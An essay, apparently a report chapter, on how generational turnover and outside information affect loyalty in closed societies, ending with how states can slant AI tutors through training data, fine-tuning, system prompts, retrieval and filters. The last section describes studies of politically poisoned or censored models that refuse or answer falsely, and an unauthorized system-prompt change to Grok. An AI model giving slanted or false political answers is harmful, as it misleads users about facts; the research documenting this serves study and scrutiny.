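The doubts of young Soviet citizens did not by themselves change who led the country. Lost belief weakens a regime in the way premise 1 describes only as older believers die or retire and younger doubters take their place, a process known as generational replacement. A state that used AI to raise loyal children would depend on the same process, so the speed of replacement matters to both reformers and dictators.

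### Newcomers to an old culture

In *The Problem of Generations*, the sociologist Karl Mannheim (1928) imagined a society in which one generation lived forever and no other followed it. Once its members had settled on a way of thinking, they would probably keep it. In real societies, new people keep meeting the culture for the first time, which Mannheim calls "fresh contact". Some accumulated knowledge is lost, but the newcomers also find it easier to drop ideas that are no longer useful.

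Mannheim thought that people hold on to what they learned from their own experience much more firmly than what others told them. A woman who went hungry before the revolution knows from experience why she supports the party, while her grandson has only heard from his teacher that people went hungry. An AI tutor could tell the boy the story more vividly than any teacher, but he would still be learning about hunger he hadn't experienced himself.

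People of the same age form a generation only if they live through the same events, so young people in China and Germany in 1800 did not belong to the same one. Even people who live through the same events may split into rival groups that draw opposite lessons from them. Mannheim called these groups generation units.

*The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (1985), an essay by the demographer Norman Ryder first published in 1965, calls this turnover "demographic metabolism". A society outlives its members by taking in a new cohort every year, and each cohort both threatens stability and offers a chance for change.

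### Age, period and cohort

Suppose a survey finds that 25-year-olds trust the government less than 65-year-olds do. People may simply become more trusting as they age, in which case the government can wait for the young to do so. Or the young may belong to a cohort that learned to distrust the government and will continue to, in which case it will lose support as older, more trusting people die.

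Repeating the survey for decades does not fully solve the problem, as Ghitza and colleagues found with American voters. Fosse (2023), in *Dissecting the Lexis Table*, sets it out in a simple equation. If A is age, P the survey year (or period) and C the birth year (or cohort), then an attitude Y is

Y = μ + αA + πP + γC

Since P = A + C, this is the same as

Y = μ + (α + π)A + (γ + π)C

Surveys can measure the two sums in brackets but not the three separate effects. If everyone becomes one point more loyal each calendar year, the results look the same as if people gained a point with each year of age and each year's new cohort started a point higher than the last.

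Ryder's solution, as Fosse reconstructs it, was to stop trying to isolate the three effects. Researchers can still measure how each cohort changes as it ages (α + π) and how successive cohorts differ at the same age (γ + π).

### Splitting a change in two

A population's average opinion can change because its members change their minds or because different people now make up the population. Suppose a country has three adult cohorts of equal size, and 70% of the oldest, 60% of the middle and 50% of the youngest support the regime. Average support is 60%. The oldest cohort then dies, and a new one enters with 40% support. The average falls to 50%, although nobody has changed their mind.

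If support also falls by 5 points in each of the two cohorts that remain, the average drops further, to 46.7%. The two parts are

- replacement: ⅓ × (40 − 70) = −10 points,
- change within cohorts: ⅔ × (−5) = −3.3 points.

Replacement accounts for three-quarters of the fall here, but it is slow. If each cohort covers twenty birth years, those 10 points take twenty years to appear, or half a point a year. A lost war could take 5 points off every cohort in a month. Replacement also has no effect unless the people entering differ from the people leaving.

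### What the surveys show

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart made the best-known case that generational replacement changes a society's values. He argued that people who grow up in economic security care more about free speech and having a say in government than about order and stable prices. He called these values postmaterialist and thought they spread mainly as secure young cohorts replaced poorer old ones. But Inglehart (2007) also allowed that inherited values can gradually erode when first-hand experience contradicts them.

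Abramson and Inglehart (1992), in *Generational Replacement and Value Change in Eight West European Societies*, found that generational replacement was the main cause of the trend towards postmaterialism in France, Italy and Ireland between the early 1970s and 1990, and contributed to it in four other countries. In a method close to Mannheim's thought experiment, they calculated what the average level of postmaterialism would have been if the original cohorts had never died and no new ones had arrived, then compared this with the real average.

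Tormos (2012), in *Postmaterialist Values and Adult Political Learning*, repeated the calculation for six of the countries using data up to 1999. Until 1984 the imaginary population without replacement showed no upward trend, but those were years of economic crisis and high inflation, which made people of all ages worry more about prices. From 1970 to 1999, change within cohorts accounted for 63–76% of the growth in postmaterialism, depending on how Tormos treated the oldest cohorts as they dwindled. These shares are rough because they compare fitted trend lines, and the main line rises by about 27 points while the actual index rose by 15.

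Replacement looks more important in the United States. Hout (2022), in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, compared 283 attitudes, behaviours and other characteristics in surveys from 1972 to 2018. For 195 of them (69%), differences between cohorts were larger than changes within cohorts. They were much larger for views on premarital sex and the civil liberties of atheists, for example. But the questions closest to disaffection, which asked about confidence in the people running Congress, the executive branch, the press and the banks, showed change mainly within cohorts.

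Danigelis, Hardy and Cutler (2007) found in *Population Aging, Intracohort Aging, and Sociopolitical Attitudes* that Americans over 60 often changed their attitudes more than those aged 18 to 39 did, usually towards tolerance. This need not contradict Kiley and Vaisey, whose method cannot detect a whole population changing its attitudes together.

The most relevant evidence comes from Russia, where people raised under one regime had to judge another. *Generation, Age, and Time* (Mishler and Rose, 2007) uses 14 national surveys from 1992 to 2005 in which Russians rated both the Soviet system and the new one from −100 to 100. Ratings of the new system changed by an average of 35 points over time, while generations differed by an average of 15 points. For the Soviet system, the figures were 30 and 24 points.

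Russians born before 1945 rated the Soviet system at +15 in 1992 and +51 in 2001. Among those born after 1965, the rating rose from −3 to +21 by 1998. Every generation grew fonder of the Soviet system after it ended. Support for the new regime depended much more on how people judged the economy, corruption and their own freedom than on when they were born. If opinions of a regime generally behave like this, a good or bad decade could still change a generation's view of its regime, whether that generation started out well taught or sceptical.

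### Gorbachev's generation

Replacement can be much faster at the top. Leonid Brezhnev and his two successors, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, all died between November 1982 and March 1985. All three had begun their careers under Stalin, and their deaths within 28 months passed power to Gorbachev's generation.

Gorbachev was almost 25, near the end of the impressionable years, when Khrushchev denounced Stalin in February 1956. As a youth league official in southern Russia, he had to explain the speech to local members. His future ally Alexander Yakovlev, who was 32, worked at Party headquarters in Moscow. Many reformers later called themselves children of the Twentieth Congress, after the meeting where Khrushchev spoke. They had learned that the Party could be terribly wrong and might correct itself.

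This is probably the best case for premise 1, because the reformers' values differed from those of the men they replaced. But they had held high office for years without attempting anything so drastic, until deaths among the top leaders gave them the opportunity and a stagnating economy gave them a reason. Yakovlev had also spent ten years as ambassador to Canada, which fits Caplan's view that officials lost their faith by seeing richer countries.

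The opponents of Gorbachev and his circle belonged to the same generation. Of the eight men who led the coup against him in August 1991, five were younger than he was. Three of them, including his vice-president, were 18 or 19 when Khrushchev denounced Stalin in 1956, the age when the speech should have influenced them most. The coup leaders and Gorbachev's circle were different "generation units" in Mannheim's sense, so nobody could have predicted from these men's birth dates which side they would take.

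### South Korea's students

The South Koreans who went to university in the 1980s grew up under the military-backed ruler Park Chung-hee. Their schools taught anti-communism and had them memorize a charter on their duty to the nation. But many came to reject the government's right to rule, especially after troops killed large numbers of civilians in Gwangju in May 1980. Unlike their parents, they had no memories of the Korean War to make them fear disorder or an invasion from the North.

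Values had changed, but the students protested for seven years without bringing down Park's successor, Chun Doo-hwan. In January 1987 police tortured a student, Park Jong-chul, to death, and in April Chun broke off talks on letting voters choose the president directly. That June, office workers joined the students in the streets. The government also had to consider the Olympics, due to be held in Seoul the following year, and it gave way within weeks.

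The students had kept an opposition alive, but they needed older people's anger and good timing to win. Even then, Chun's chosen successor won the presidential election that December with about 37% of the vote, because the opposition ran rival candidates.

### The uprisings since 2024

Protesters from Generation Z (born between about 1997 and 2012) have helped remove several governments since 2024. The table draws on Dhar's *Who inherits the Gen Z uprisings?* (2026) and, for Serbia, AsiaOne's *'Nobody heard us'* (2026).

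| Country | Immediate cause or main complaint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, 2024 | Quotas for government jobs | Sheikh Hasina fled after 15 years in power and an estimated 1,400 deaths |
| Nepal, 2025 | A ban on social media platforms | Prime Minister K.P. Sharma Oli fell within two days, after at least 77 deaths |
| Madagascar, 2025 | Power cuts and water shortages | President Andry Rajoelina left on a French military aircraft |
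| Serbia, 2024–2026 | Perceived corruption and growing authoritarianism | Aleksandar Vučić lost power in an election in October 2026 |

Grievances explain most of this better than a change in values does. Niraula and Sharma (2026), in *Gen Z‑led uprisings across Asia*, trace the Asian protests to anger at corruption and blocked opportunity. In Madagascar the taps ran dry, and people do not need new political values to object to that. Nepal's ban affected millions of young people on the same day, giving them a common complaint.

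Bangladesh is a less clear-cut case. The disputed quota reserved 30% of government jobs for descendants of people who fought for independence in 1971, and Hasina's party based much of its claim to rule on having led that struggle. Students could honour the fighters and still deny that the fighters' grandchildren deserved the jobs. The party was relying on the memory of a war that no student had lived through, a problem Mannheim would have recognized. Serbia's students also objected to how their country was governed, so values may have mattered there too, but nobody can say how much they mattered without surveys that compare these young people with earlier cohorts at the same age.

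Similar anger has appeared in long-established democracies. *How Gen Z protests have spiralled across the world* (Misra, 2026) reports that the recent unrest in France began with pupils angry about the state of their schools. One 17-year-old near Paris described rats and a collapsed roof. A patriotic AI tutor might persuade such a pupil to blame someone other than the government, but the school would still be in disrepair.

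Removing a leader does not determine who rules next. In August 2026, Niraula and Sharma judged that Nepal was the only Asian country where an angry youth movement had brought about a transfer of governing power. These cases are also weak evidence of how people escape indoctrination, because none of the four countries had closed off outside information or taught a single doctrine as thoroughly as the Soviet Union did.

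### When the young are the believers

In his 1928 essay, Mannheim warned against assuming that young people are progressive and their elders conservative. His example was Germany's student fraternities, parts of which were less progressive than the old liberals. In 1931, before Hitler became chancellor, Nazi students won control of the national student union. They had done much of their schooling under the democratic Weimar Republic, so in German universities a new generation was weakening a democracy.

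China's Red Guards were among the first pupils to do all their schooling under communist rule, and many worshipped Mao. Their education had succeeded if judged by their devotion to him. But they attacked Party officials, so a generation of believers can endanger the people who run a regime.

Generational replacement may be working against democracy in some places today. Sunde (2022) estimates that support for democracy rises with age and is lower in more recent cohorts, most clearly in Western democracies. Like any attempt to separate the effects of age from those of cohort, the estimate depends on assumptions that the survey data cannot confirm.

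Russia shows how badly forecasts based on replacement can fail. In surveys from 1999, the political scientist Michael McFaul found that younger Russians were more likely to embrace democratic ideas, although even they liked a reformed Soviet system best. A forecast based on replacement would have been that Russia would become more democratic as its oldest citizens died. Instead, the government had become far more repressive by the time it invaded Ukraine in 2022, when Russians who were 25 in 1999 were 48. Mishler and Rose had already noticed that the youngest generation rated both Boris Yeltsin and Vladimir Putin more highly as president than older people did, and that its support for Putin was growing.

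The 2021 protests in support of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny drew a crowd of mixed ages with very few minors, according to Carnegie, although Russian officials blamed the protests on misled children. Polls in 2022 and 2023 by the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, generally found the war in Ukraine least popular among the youngest adults, though most of them still said they supported the army's actions. Some of that support may have been insincere, because criticizing the army had become a crime.

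The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston found in surveys of Beijing residents between 1998 and 2015 that older people were more nationalistic than younger people, despite young Chinese people's reputation for fierce nationalism. Those surveys covered one city and mostly predate Xi Jinping's expansion of patriotic education. Cantoni and colleagues' textbook study cannot show how young people's views differ from older people's, because it compared young people only with one another. Neither country's young people are clearly the regime's strongest supporters or clearly likely to bring it down.

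### Why a new generation takes 75 years

Mannheim retells a thought experiment by the philosopher David Hume. If human generations replaced one another all at once, as butterflies do, each could choose its own form of government. But generations overlap, so newcomers always find a government in place and older people attached to it. The same overlap would slow a state that wanted to raise an entire population on AI tutors.

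Suppose everyone lives to 75, the same number of people are born each year, and the programme starts with newborns. After *t* years it has reached *t*/75 of the population. It reaches no adults for the first 18 years, and after that it has reached (*t* − 18)/57 of them.

| Years since the start | Share of population raised by the programme | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 24% | 0% |
| 30 | 40% | 21% |
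| 50 | 67% | 56% |
| 75 | 100% | 100% |

A programme that began with newborns in 2027 would cover everyone by 2102. If its graduates came to power at 54, as Gorbachev did, the first would lead the country in 2081. The Soviet state lasted 74 years, one year less than the programme would take to cover everyone.

A state could move faster by enrolling every child under 18 at once. After about 29 years, half of all adults would have had at least some of the programme, although the oldest of them would have started as teenagers. Low birth rates slow the change, and Abramson and Inglehart expected them to make replacement less important in Western Europe. China recorded about 9.5 million births in 2024 in a population of 1.4 billion. At that rate, twenty years of births would equal only 14% of today's population, about half the share in the table's imaginary country.

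For the first two decades or so, nearly all the parents of children in the programme would have grown up without it, and so would the officials who decided what the tutor should teach. An AI tutor could replace teachers who doubted the ideology sooner than a teacher-training college could, but it could not replace the parents, who would remember life before the programme.

The 75-year timetable applies only to values that people have to acquire in childhood. Adults can use AI companions too, and the Russian surveys show that adults change their minds about a regime within a few years. However, they did so mainly because of their experience of the economy and the government. The section "How far does conversation with AI change what people believe?" discusses whether conversation can have the same effect.

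Longer lives would slow the replacement of generations. The philosopher Auguste Comte speculated that doubling or halving the human lifespan would change the pace of progress, because older people would hold it back for a longer or shorter time. If medicine raised the typical lifespan to 100, a programme for newborns would need a century to reach everyone. That would help a regime whose present adults were already loyal and hinder one that needed to replace disloyal adults.

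## What does outside information do to young people in closed societies?

By the 1980s, 85–90% of East Germans regularly watched West German television. The programmes were in German, and some covered East German politics. If contact with the outside world undermines the beliefs that a regime teaches its children, it should have done so in East Germany. Many scholars thought it had, but hardly anyone had tested the idea before Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, analysed surveys that the East German state had kept secret.

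Earlier evidence came mostly from interviews with refugees and travellers. Interviewees who listened to Western radio held more pro-Western views than those who did not, but people who already doubted the regime had more reason to tune in. Some young Soviet citizens compared their bare shops with what they had heard about the West, but Yurchak describes others who loved Western rock music and saw no conflict with their socialist ideals.

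### Television from the other Germany

Hills and distance kept West German television signals out of most of Dresden, a district in the south-east of East Germany. Between November 1988 and February 1989, the Central Institute for Youth Research surveyed 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, in Dresden and seven other districts. They answered anonymously, putting unmarked forms into a sealed urn. In Dresden, 64% never watched West German television, while in the other districts 65% watched it daily.

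Kern and Hainmueller compared places instead of comparing viewers with non-viewers, because people choose what to watch but do not choose where the hills are. In its simplest form, their estimate is

effect of watching = (support elsewhere − support in Dresden) ÷ (share watching elsewhere − share watching in Dresden)

About 98% of respondents outside Dresden watched at least occasionally, compared with 32% in Dresden, a gap of 66 percentage points. If support for the regime were 0.13 points higher outside Dresden, the effect of watching would be 0.13 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.2 points.

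The method works only if television was the one relevant difference between Dresden and the other districts. Kern and Hainmueller found that Dresden was similar to them in housing, jobs, pollution and 1946 voting. Few people could have moved to or from Dresden because of television, since East Germans moved to another county on average once in 64 years.

Watching West German television made young East Germans more supportive of the communist regime. They were more convinced of Marxism-Leninism, felt closer to East Germany and agreed more with how the state used its power. The effects were between 0.19 and 0.26 points on a four-point scale, or about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation, which is larger than the effect of China's new textbooks.

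The most likely explanation is that people watched for fun. Television raised viewers' satisfaction with their leisure options by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. It may also have made some of them think less of the West by showing crime and unemployment there, but the evidence for that is weaker.

Applications to emigrate fit the survey. In 1988 the Dresden district had 16.4 new applications per 1,000 residents, more than twice the average for the eight districts. Within Dresden, the counties that received no West German television also had more than twice the application rate of those that received some. In the town of Weissenberg, local officials reported that everyone who had applied to leave withdrew their application after residents put up an illegal satellite dish. The officials wanted to keep the dish, so they had a motive to exaggerate. But the Politburo, whose youth squads had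 torn down aerials in the 1960s, lifted most restrictions on private dishes in August 1988.

These results measure the net effect of everything on West German television, so the news may have weakened support while the films and game shows strengthened it. Some of the gap may also come from resentment in Dresden, where people knew that nearly everyone else could watch. The Berlin Wall fell nine months after the last interviews, so Western entertainment did not make the regime secure.

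### Free access in Beijing

Hills blocked West German television in parts of East Germany, and residents had no choice about it. Chinese students can get around the Great Firewall, the state's system for blocking foreign websites, with software that costs at most about $25 a month. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) tested what happens when students get this access for free.

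In November 2015, researchers recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two Beijing universities, most of them at one of the country's best. They set aside 331 who already used software to get around internet censorship and randomly gave 963 of the rest a fast, reliable version free for 18 months. They also encouraged 650 of these 963 students to read foreign news for four months. They sent newsletters about blocked websites for the first two months and four short quizzes over the next two. The quizzes paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which students could find on the front page of the *New York Times*' Chinese edition.

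Without the encouragement, only 55% of students activated the software, while 86% of students who won a free account with Youku, a Chinese video service, activated it within a week. Active users of the software mostly visited sites such as Google and YouTube, and fewer than 5% of them regularly read foreign news.

The quizzes changed what students read, but the newsletters made little difference. Students kept reading after the payments stopped, spending an average of 3.4 minutes a week more on the *New York Times* than those who had received only the software. That increase is about a quarter of the 12.9 minutes that the paper's American subscribers averaged. When the free access ran out, 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew it.

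The table shows how the encouraged students differed from the others in April 2017, 13 months after the last quiz.

| Measure | Students with free access and encouragement |
|---|---|
| Questions on seven recent censored events | Answered 0.9 more correctly |
| Forecast of China's growth in 2017 | 5.9%, about 0.9 points lower |
| Trust in the central government (0–10) | 1.6 points lower |
| Rating of the government's economic performance (0–10) | 1.3 points lower |
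| Plans to apply to a foreign graduate school | 13.5 percentage points more common |
| Taking part in protests and local voting | No change |

Chen and Yang estimate that foreign news had a median persuasion rate of about 45%, compared with 8% for China's new textbooks. The 45% figure applies only to students who became active users because of the experiment, so the gap is probably smaller than it looks. The comparison still suggests that a few minutes of foreign news a week can undo a good deal of what students were taught in school.

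Not all of the students' beliefs became more accurate. The encouraged group expected the Shanghai stock index to end 2017 at 3,046, but it ended the year at 3,307, and they overestimated American growth by more than the other students did.

Fear does not seem to explain why so few students looked at foreign news unprompted. When asked directly, about 69% said they did not completely trust the central government, and a list experiment, which hides individual answers, produced almost the same figure. Nearly all the students knew that censorship existed, but they underestimated how much a foreign newspaper would add to what they had already read. They corrected this only after reading one for a while.

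Neundorf and Pop-Eleches expect people who have heard a consistent message from every source to resist information that contradicts it. In Chen and Yang's study in Beijing, however, the students who began with the most favourable views of the government changed the most. Their views also had the most room to become less favourable, and Chen and Yang warn against reading too much into comparisons between subgroups.

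### What roommates learned

The encouraged students lived in rooms of four, which let Chen and Yang measure how far news spread. When one student knew about a censored event from foreign news, each roommate without access was about 12 percentage points more likely to know about it. An informed student with three such roommates therefore informs about 0.36 other students on average, too few to keep a story spreading from room to room. Students may also inform friends outside the room, but Chen and Yang could not observe this.

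News of big stories spread more easily between roommates. The Panama Papers were leaked files on offshore companies that embarrassed leaders' families around the world. Among students without access, 56% of those with no encouraged roommate could answer a question about the papers, compared with 78% of those with one encouraged roommate.

A student who has never heard of an event cannot ask about it, so an informed student has to raise the subject, which may feel riskier than reading about it alone. The informed students also tended to assume that everyone else already knew about such events.

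Chen and Yang used these estimates to simulate a whole student population. Giving everyone free software would raise the share who knew about the Panama Papers from about 65% to 68%. Adding the encouragement would raise it to 98%, and around half of the increase would come from roommates.

The simulation assumes that the government would not react, which is unlikely. The participants were also unusually able students, studied during two eventful years. They still had free access for nearly all of the time their views were changing, so the experiment cannot show whether those views would last if the students went back to censored news.

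### Dramas and markets in North Korea

North Korea relies far less on its citizens being uninterested in outside information. Almost nobody can use the internet, and the law requires radios and televisions to receive only state channels. But the famine of the 1990s wrecked the state's food rationing, and families survived by trading in informal markets. People who grew up with these markets are often called the *jangmadang* (market) generation. Traders also supplied South Korean dramas, films and pop music, at first on discs and later on memory sticks.

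Young people could therefore lose faith in the state for two reasons. They could see that their food came from the market rather than the state, and they could watch South Koreans living far better than their teachers had said. Because the same traders often supplied both the food and the films, the two influences are hard to separate. Dramas may also do more political damage in North Korea than they did in East Germany, where most people already knew that the West was richer.

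The fullest recent account of the government's response is OHCHR's *Situation of human rights in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2025), a report by the UN human rights office. It describes three laws that bear directly on the young:

- The Law on Rejecting Reactionary Thought and Culture (2020) targets foreign films, music and publications.
- The Youth Education Guarantee Law (2021) concerns how young people are brought up and behave.
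- The Law on Protecting the Pyongyang Cultural Language (2023) targets speech that departs from the approved style, including South Korean slang.

These laws and a 2015 change to the criminal code allow severe punishments, including death, for acts such as spreading foreign media. OHCHR notes that the laws apply the death penalty more broadly than the country's law on intentional killing. The language law is also indirect evidence of demand for foreign media, since a government has little reason to ban slang that nobody uses.

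Enforcement has become harsher too. Before the pandemic, people caught with foreign media could often pay a bribe, and escapees said that those arrested went free after "revolutionary" education. The crackdown intensified from 2018 and again from 2020, with public trials and several public executions. A task force called Group 109 searches homes and devices without warrants. James Heenan, who represents the UN office in Seoul, said in a briefing carried by UNOG Newsroom that the death penalty applied to distributing foreign media on a certain scale, not to just watching it.

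The government has also severely restricted private trade in grain and medicine and begun selling both itself. This makes young people more dependent on the state and leaves smugglers with fewer places to hide.

Chen and Yang found that students in Beijing had little interest in uncensored news even when they were given access to it. In North Korea the problem is the reverse, since access is restricted but people reportedly still risk prison to watch foreign soap operas. East Germany showed, however, that people can want foreign entertainment without wanting a different government.

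### What refugees can and cannot show

Nearly everything known about North Korean audiences comes from people who left. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) interviewed 314 of them. Human Rights Watch (2025) notes that the UN findings confirm many of its own from the year before, but both organizations depend on a small pool of witnesses that is no longer growing quickly. South Korea counted 1,047 arrivals from the North in 2019 and 63 in 2021, after the border closed.

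Refugees can describe how a search worked, what a bribe cost and which dramas their friends liked, but surveys of them are a poor measure of how many North Koreans watch foreign dramas. Suppose 20% of North Koreans watch them, and watching has no effect on loyalty, but viewers are four times as likely to escape because they know smugglers. Half of all refugees would then be viewers, and a survey of refugees would give a figure more than double the true share.

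Estimates of radio access among North Koreans vary. 38 North's *North Korea Has Scored a Major Victory in the Battle Against Information* (2025) cites a 2010 survey of 250 escapees and businesspeople in China, in which 77% had a radio that could receive foreign stations. In a 2022 survey of 100 people inside the country, about one in five had a radio that tuned freely. People who own a radio do not necessarily use it. Kim Eu-jin, who fled in the 1990s, told DW that listening had been too dangerous.

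Some refugees may also exaggerate. CJR's *A Secret Program Allowed VOA to Broadcast Television into North Korea* (2025) reports that academics and journalists in Seoul say the foreign press relies too much on low-level defectors with a reason to make the regime look bad. The broadcasters' journalists reject this. Even honest refugees could not show that dramas caused their doubts, since they may have sought out the dramas because they already had doubts.

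### The broadcasters go quiet, then partly return

Foreign radio broadcasting to North Korea fell sharply in 2025, through no effort of the North's own. The Trump administration dismantled the agency behind Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, and both stopped broadcasting to the North. So did four stations that South Korea's intelligence service is believed to have run. 38 North found that daily broadcasting, added up across all frequencies, fell from 415 hours to 89. At 11 pm, a peak listening time, the number of frequencies in use dropped from 25 to six, which made the remaining ones much easier to jam. 38 North's *North Korea retargets radio jamming* reports that by the end of July the North had turned its jammers on the main remaining stations.

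The South Korean military closed one of those stations, its Voice of Freedom, in August, according to The World's *In South Korea, it’s getting harder to push for human rights* (2025). The station had supplied 24 of the remaining 89 hours of broadcasts. Voice of America had also lost a television signal that had reached North Korea since 2023 under a secret agreement with Seoul.

Some of this broadcasting has come back. In January 2026 RFA planned to restart with one original Korean programme a week, according to The Standard's *Radio Free Asia to resume Korean broadcasts to reach North*. Congress then restored funding, and RFA's chief executive said it was already broadcasting to North Korea, The Independent's *Radio Free Asia resumes China broadcasts after Congress restores funding* reported. A judge ordered more than 1,000 VOA employees back to work by 23 March, and a contributor to SWLing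 Post, a site for radio hobbyists, heard VOA programmes in Korean that month. In November an appeals court ruled that the administration had fired VOA's director illegally (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Trump administration illegally fired Voice of America director, federal appeals court rules*, 2026). It is unclear how much Korean airtime has returned.

The cuts probably affected news more than youth culture. In surveys of defectors and travellers, only about 5% had listened regularly to VOA and 7.5% to RFA, and crackly shortwave never competed well with South Korean drama. But radio carries current news, and listeners don't need a memory stick that Group 109 could find. In a 2022 survey, almost half of RFA's listeners said they passed on what they heard, so its news also reached people who didn't listen.

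Campaigners still send in recordings. The human rights group HRF (2025) counts more than 138,000 flash drives delivered, but this count cannot show how many people watched the files, believed them or dared to mention them to a friend.

### Working on curiosity

A regime can tolerate gaps in its firewall if its citizens do not want foreign news, and it can keep demand low by giving them good enough domestic media. *Remote Control*, a study of how Chinese media cover the legal system, found that commercial outlets delivered the state's message more convincingly than the official mouthpieces of earlier communist regimes and still satisfied readers. An AI system that censored some topics but answered most other questions well might have a similar effect (see "What can AI tutors and companions do that older methods could not?").

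A government can also make the outside world look frightening. *Does Negative Propaganda against Foreign Rivals Cultivate Regime-Stabilizing Attitudes?* examines more than 800,000 social media posts by Chinese state-affiliated outlets and argues that attacks on foreign rivals turn people against democracy without necessarily making them like their own government more. That would keep people from demanding change, but people who only fear the alternative are still disaffected with their government.

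Honest foreign reporting can also sometimes help the regime. *Information from Abroad* (Huang and Yeh, 2017) reports an experiment with 1,200 Chinese internet users, in which people who chose to read fairly positive foreign articles about other countries could come away thinking better of China. Huang and Yeh argue that these readers had previously imagined life abroad to be even better than the articles described.

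Visible censorship can make people curious. When China blocked *The Economist* in April 2016, students in Chen and Yang's study who noticed the block spent much more time reading it. They also cite research finding that the sudden blocking of Instagram in 2014 led many users to get round the firewall and then visit other forbidden sites for the first time. A government that wants to keep curiosity low therefore has reason to censor quietly and early, before people get used to reading a source or using a site.

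This weakens the tradeoff Caplan described between shutting the border and exposing people to demoralizing comparisons. China has let businesses reach the global internet while most students ignored the politics on it. But the students who had already paid to get past the firewall came from richer and better-connected families than other students. Those families are especially likely to produce the officials whose loss of faith Caplan considered most dangerous.

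## What can AI tutors and companions do that older methods could not?

AI tutors and companions could answer students' questions while remaining under a regime's central control. Regimes have traditionally spread their ideology through textbooks and broadcasts, which contain exactly what the ministry approved but cannot answer questions. They have also relied on teachers and youth leaders, who can answer questions but may not believe what they teach.

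AI tutors and companions run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue a conversation. Nobody writes their answers in advance, so a regime that wants those answers to follow its ideology has to influence them indirectly.

### How a model comes to hold a line

Influence can begin with the training text. A developer trains a model to predict the next word across billions of pages, and views that are common in those pages become more likely in its answers. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a large public collection of Chinese web pages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or distributed. It found that 3.1 million pages, or 1.64% of the total, shared long passages with those articles. That was about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Only 12%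 of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would miss most of the copied text.

To test the effect, Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2, an open model from the American company Meta, extra training on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its Chinese-language answers about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a version trained on 64,000 articles answered that China is a democratic country.

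A government can therefore influence foreign models without their developers' help, especially in languages with little other text. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found that the state media of all countries together supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in a large web collection, but only 0.2% of the Chinese ones. (They counted only pages on the outlets' own sites, which helps explain why their Chinese figure is lower than Waight's.)

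Next comes fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on examples of good answers and on people's choices between pairs of answers. A ministry could write the examples and always choose the more patriotic answer. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested seven small open models before and after this step. They described invented disputes between two countries and asked which had acted more justifiably. They measured each model's preference as

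log-odds = ln(probability of choosing China ÷ probability of choosing the other country)

A score of zero means no preference. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 before fine-tuning and +2.91 afterwards, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Six of the seven models moved in the direction you would expect from where their developer is based, and the three Western models became less favourable to China. But only Qwen ended up strongly pro-China.

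Bladon and Bent conclude that national bias comes from fine-tuning, not the training text. Waight's experiment shows that training text can also shift answers. Both could be right. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a model may pick up a bias from its training text that a forced choice does not reveal.

The company that runs a chatbot can also place standing instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation. It could use them to tell a tutor to speak respectfully of the ruling party, and it can change them in minutes. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt.

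Many systems look up documents before answering, which lets a ministry supply approved ones. When Li and colleagues had models consult a country's state media about territorial disputes, the answers shifted towards that country's claims. A ministry that revised its account of a war could replace the documents without retraining the model.

Finally, a filter outside the model can block a question or an answer. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write social media posts based on well-documented claims critical of China. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the model Kimi K3, used such a filter to block 55 of 200 requests.

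A copy of a model may lack some of the original's controls on what it says. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 answered questions on sensitive Chinese topics differently from a group of mostly Western models, but that a copy hosted by Amazon did not. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, and a model derived from it that acknowledged them. But *Guided Intelligence*, a report on the website of Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers struggled to remove official guidance from Chinese models. A state that ran its own tutor would not risk losing controls through copying, and it could use all of these methods at once.

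### How slanted are existing models?

Every model tested so far has some political slant, whether or not anyone intended it. For *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. Each model then rated how favourably its own description portrayed the person. The ratings depended on the language and the model's region of origin. Answers in Chinese were more favourable to pro-China figures, for example, and Western models were more favourable to advocates of equality and minority rights. American models also differed among themselves on progressive values. The tests date from late 2024, so newer models may differ.

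Waight and colleagues found a similar language effect in GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Human raters judged its Chinese answers about China more favourable to the government than its English ones 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions about other subjects. Across 37 countries, models tended to favour the government more in the local language when the country's press was less free. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, across 112 languages, answers leaned further towards Russia when the language's home countries were friendlier to Russia.

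Tests of Chinese models show more deliberate control. Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that China requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and pass a security assessment before public release. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, a 2025 version of DeepSeek refused about 36% of the questions and gave completely inaccurate answers to about 22%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o refused none. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on less sensitive topics, which suggests that weaker technology was not the main cause.

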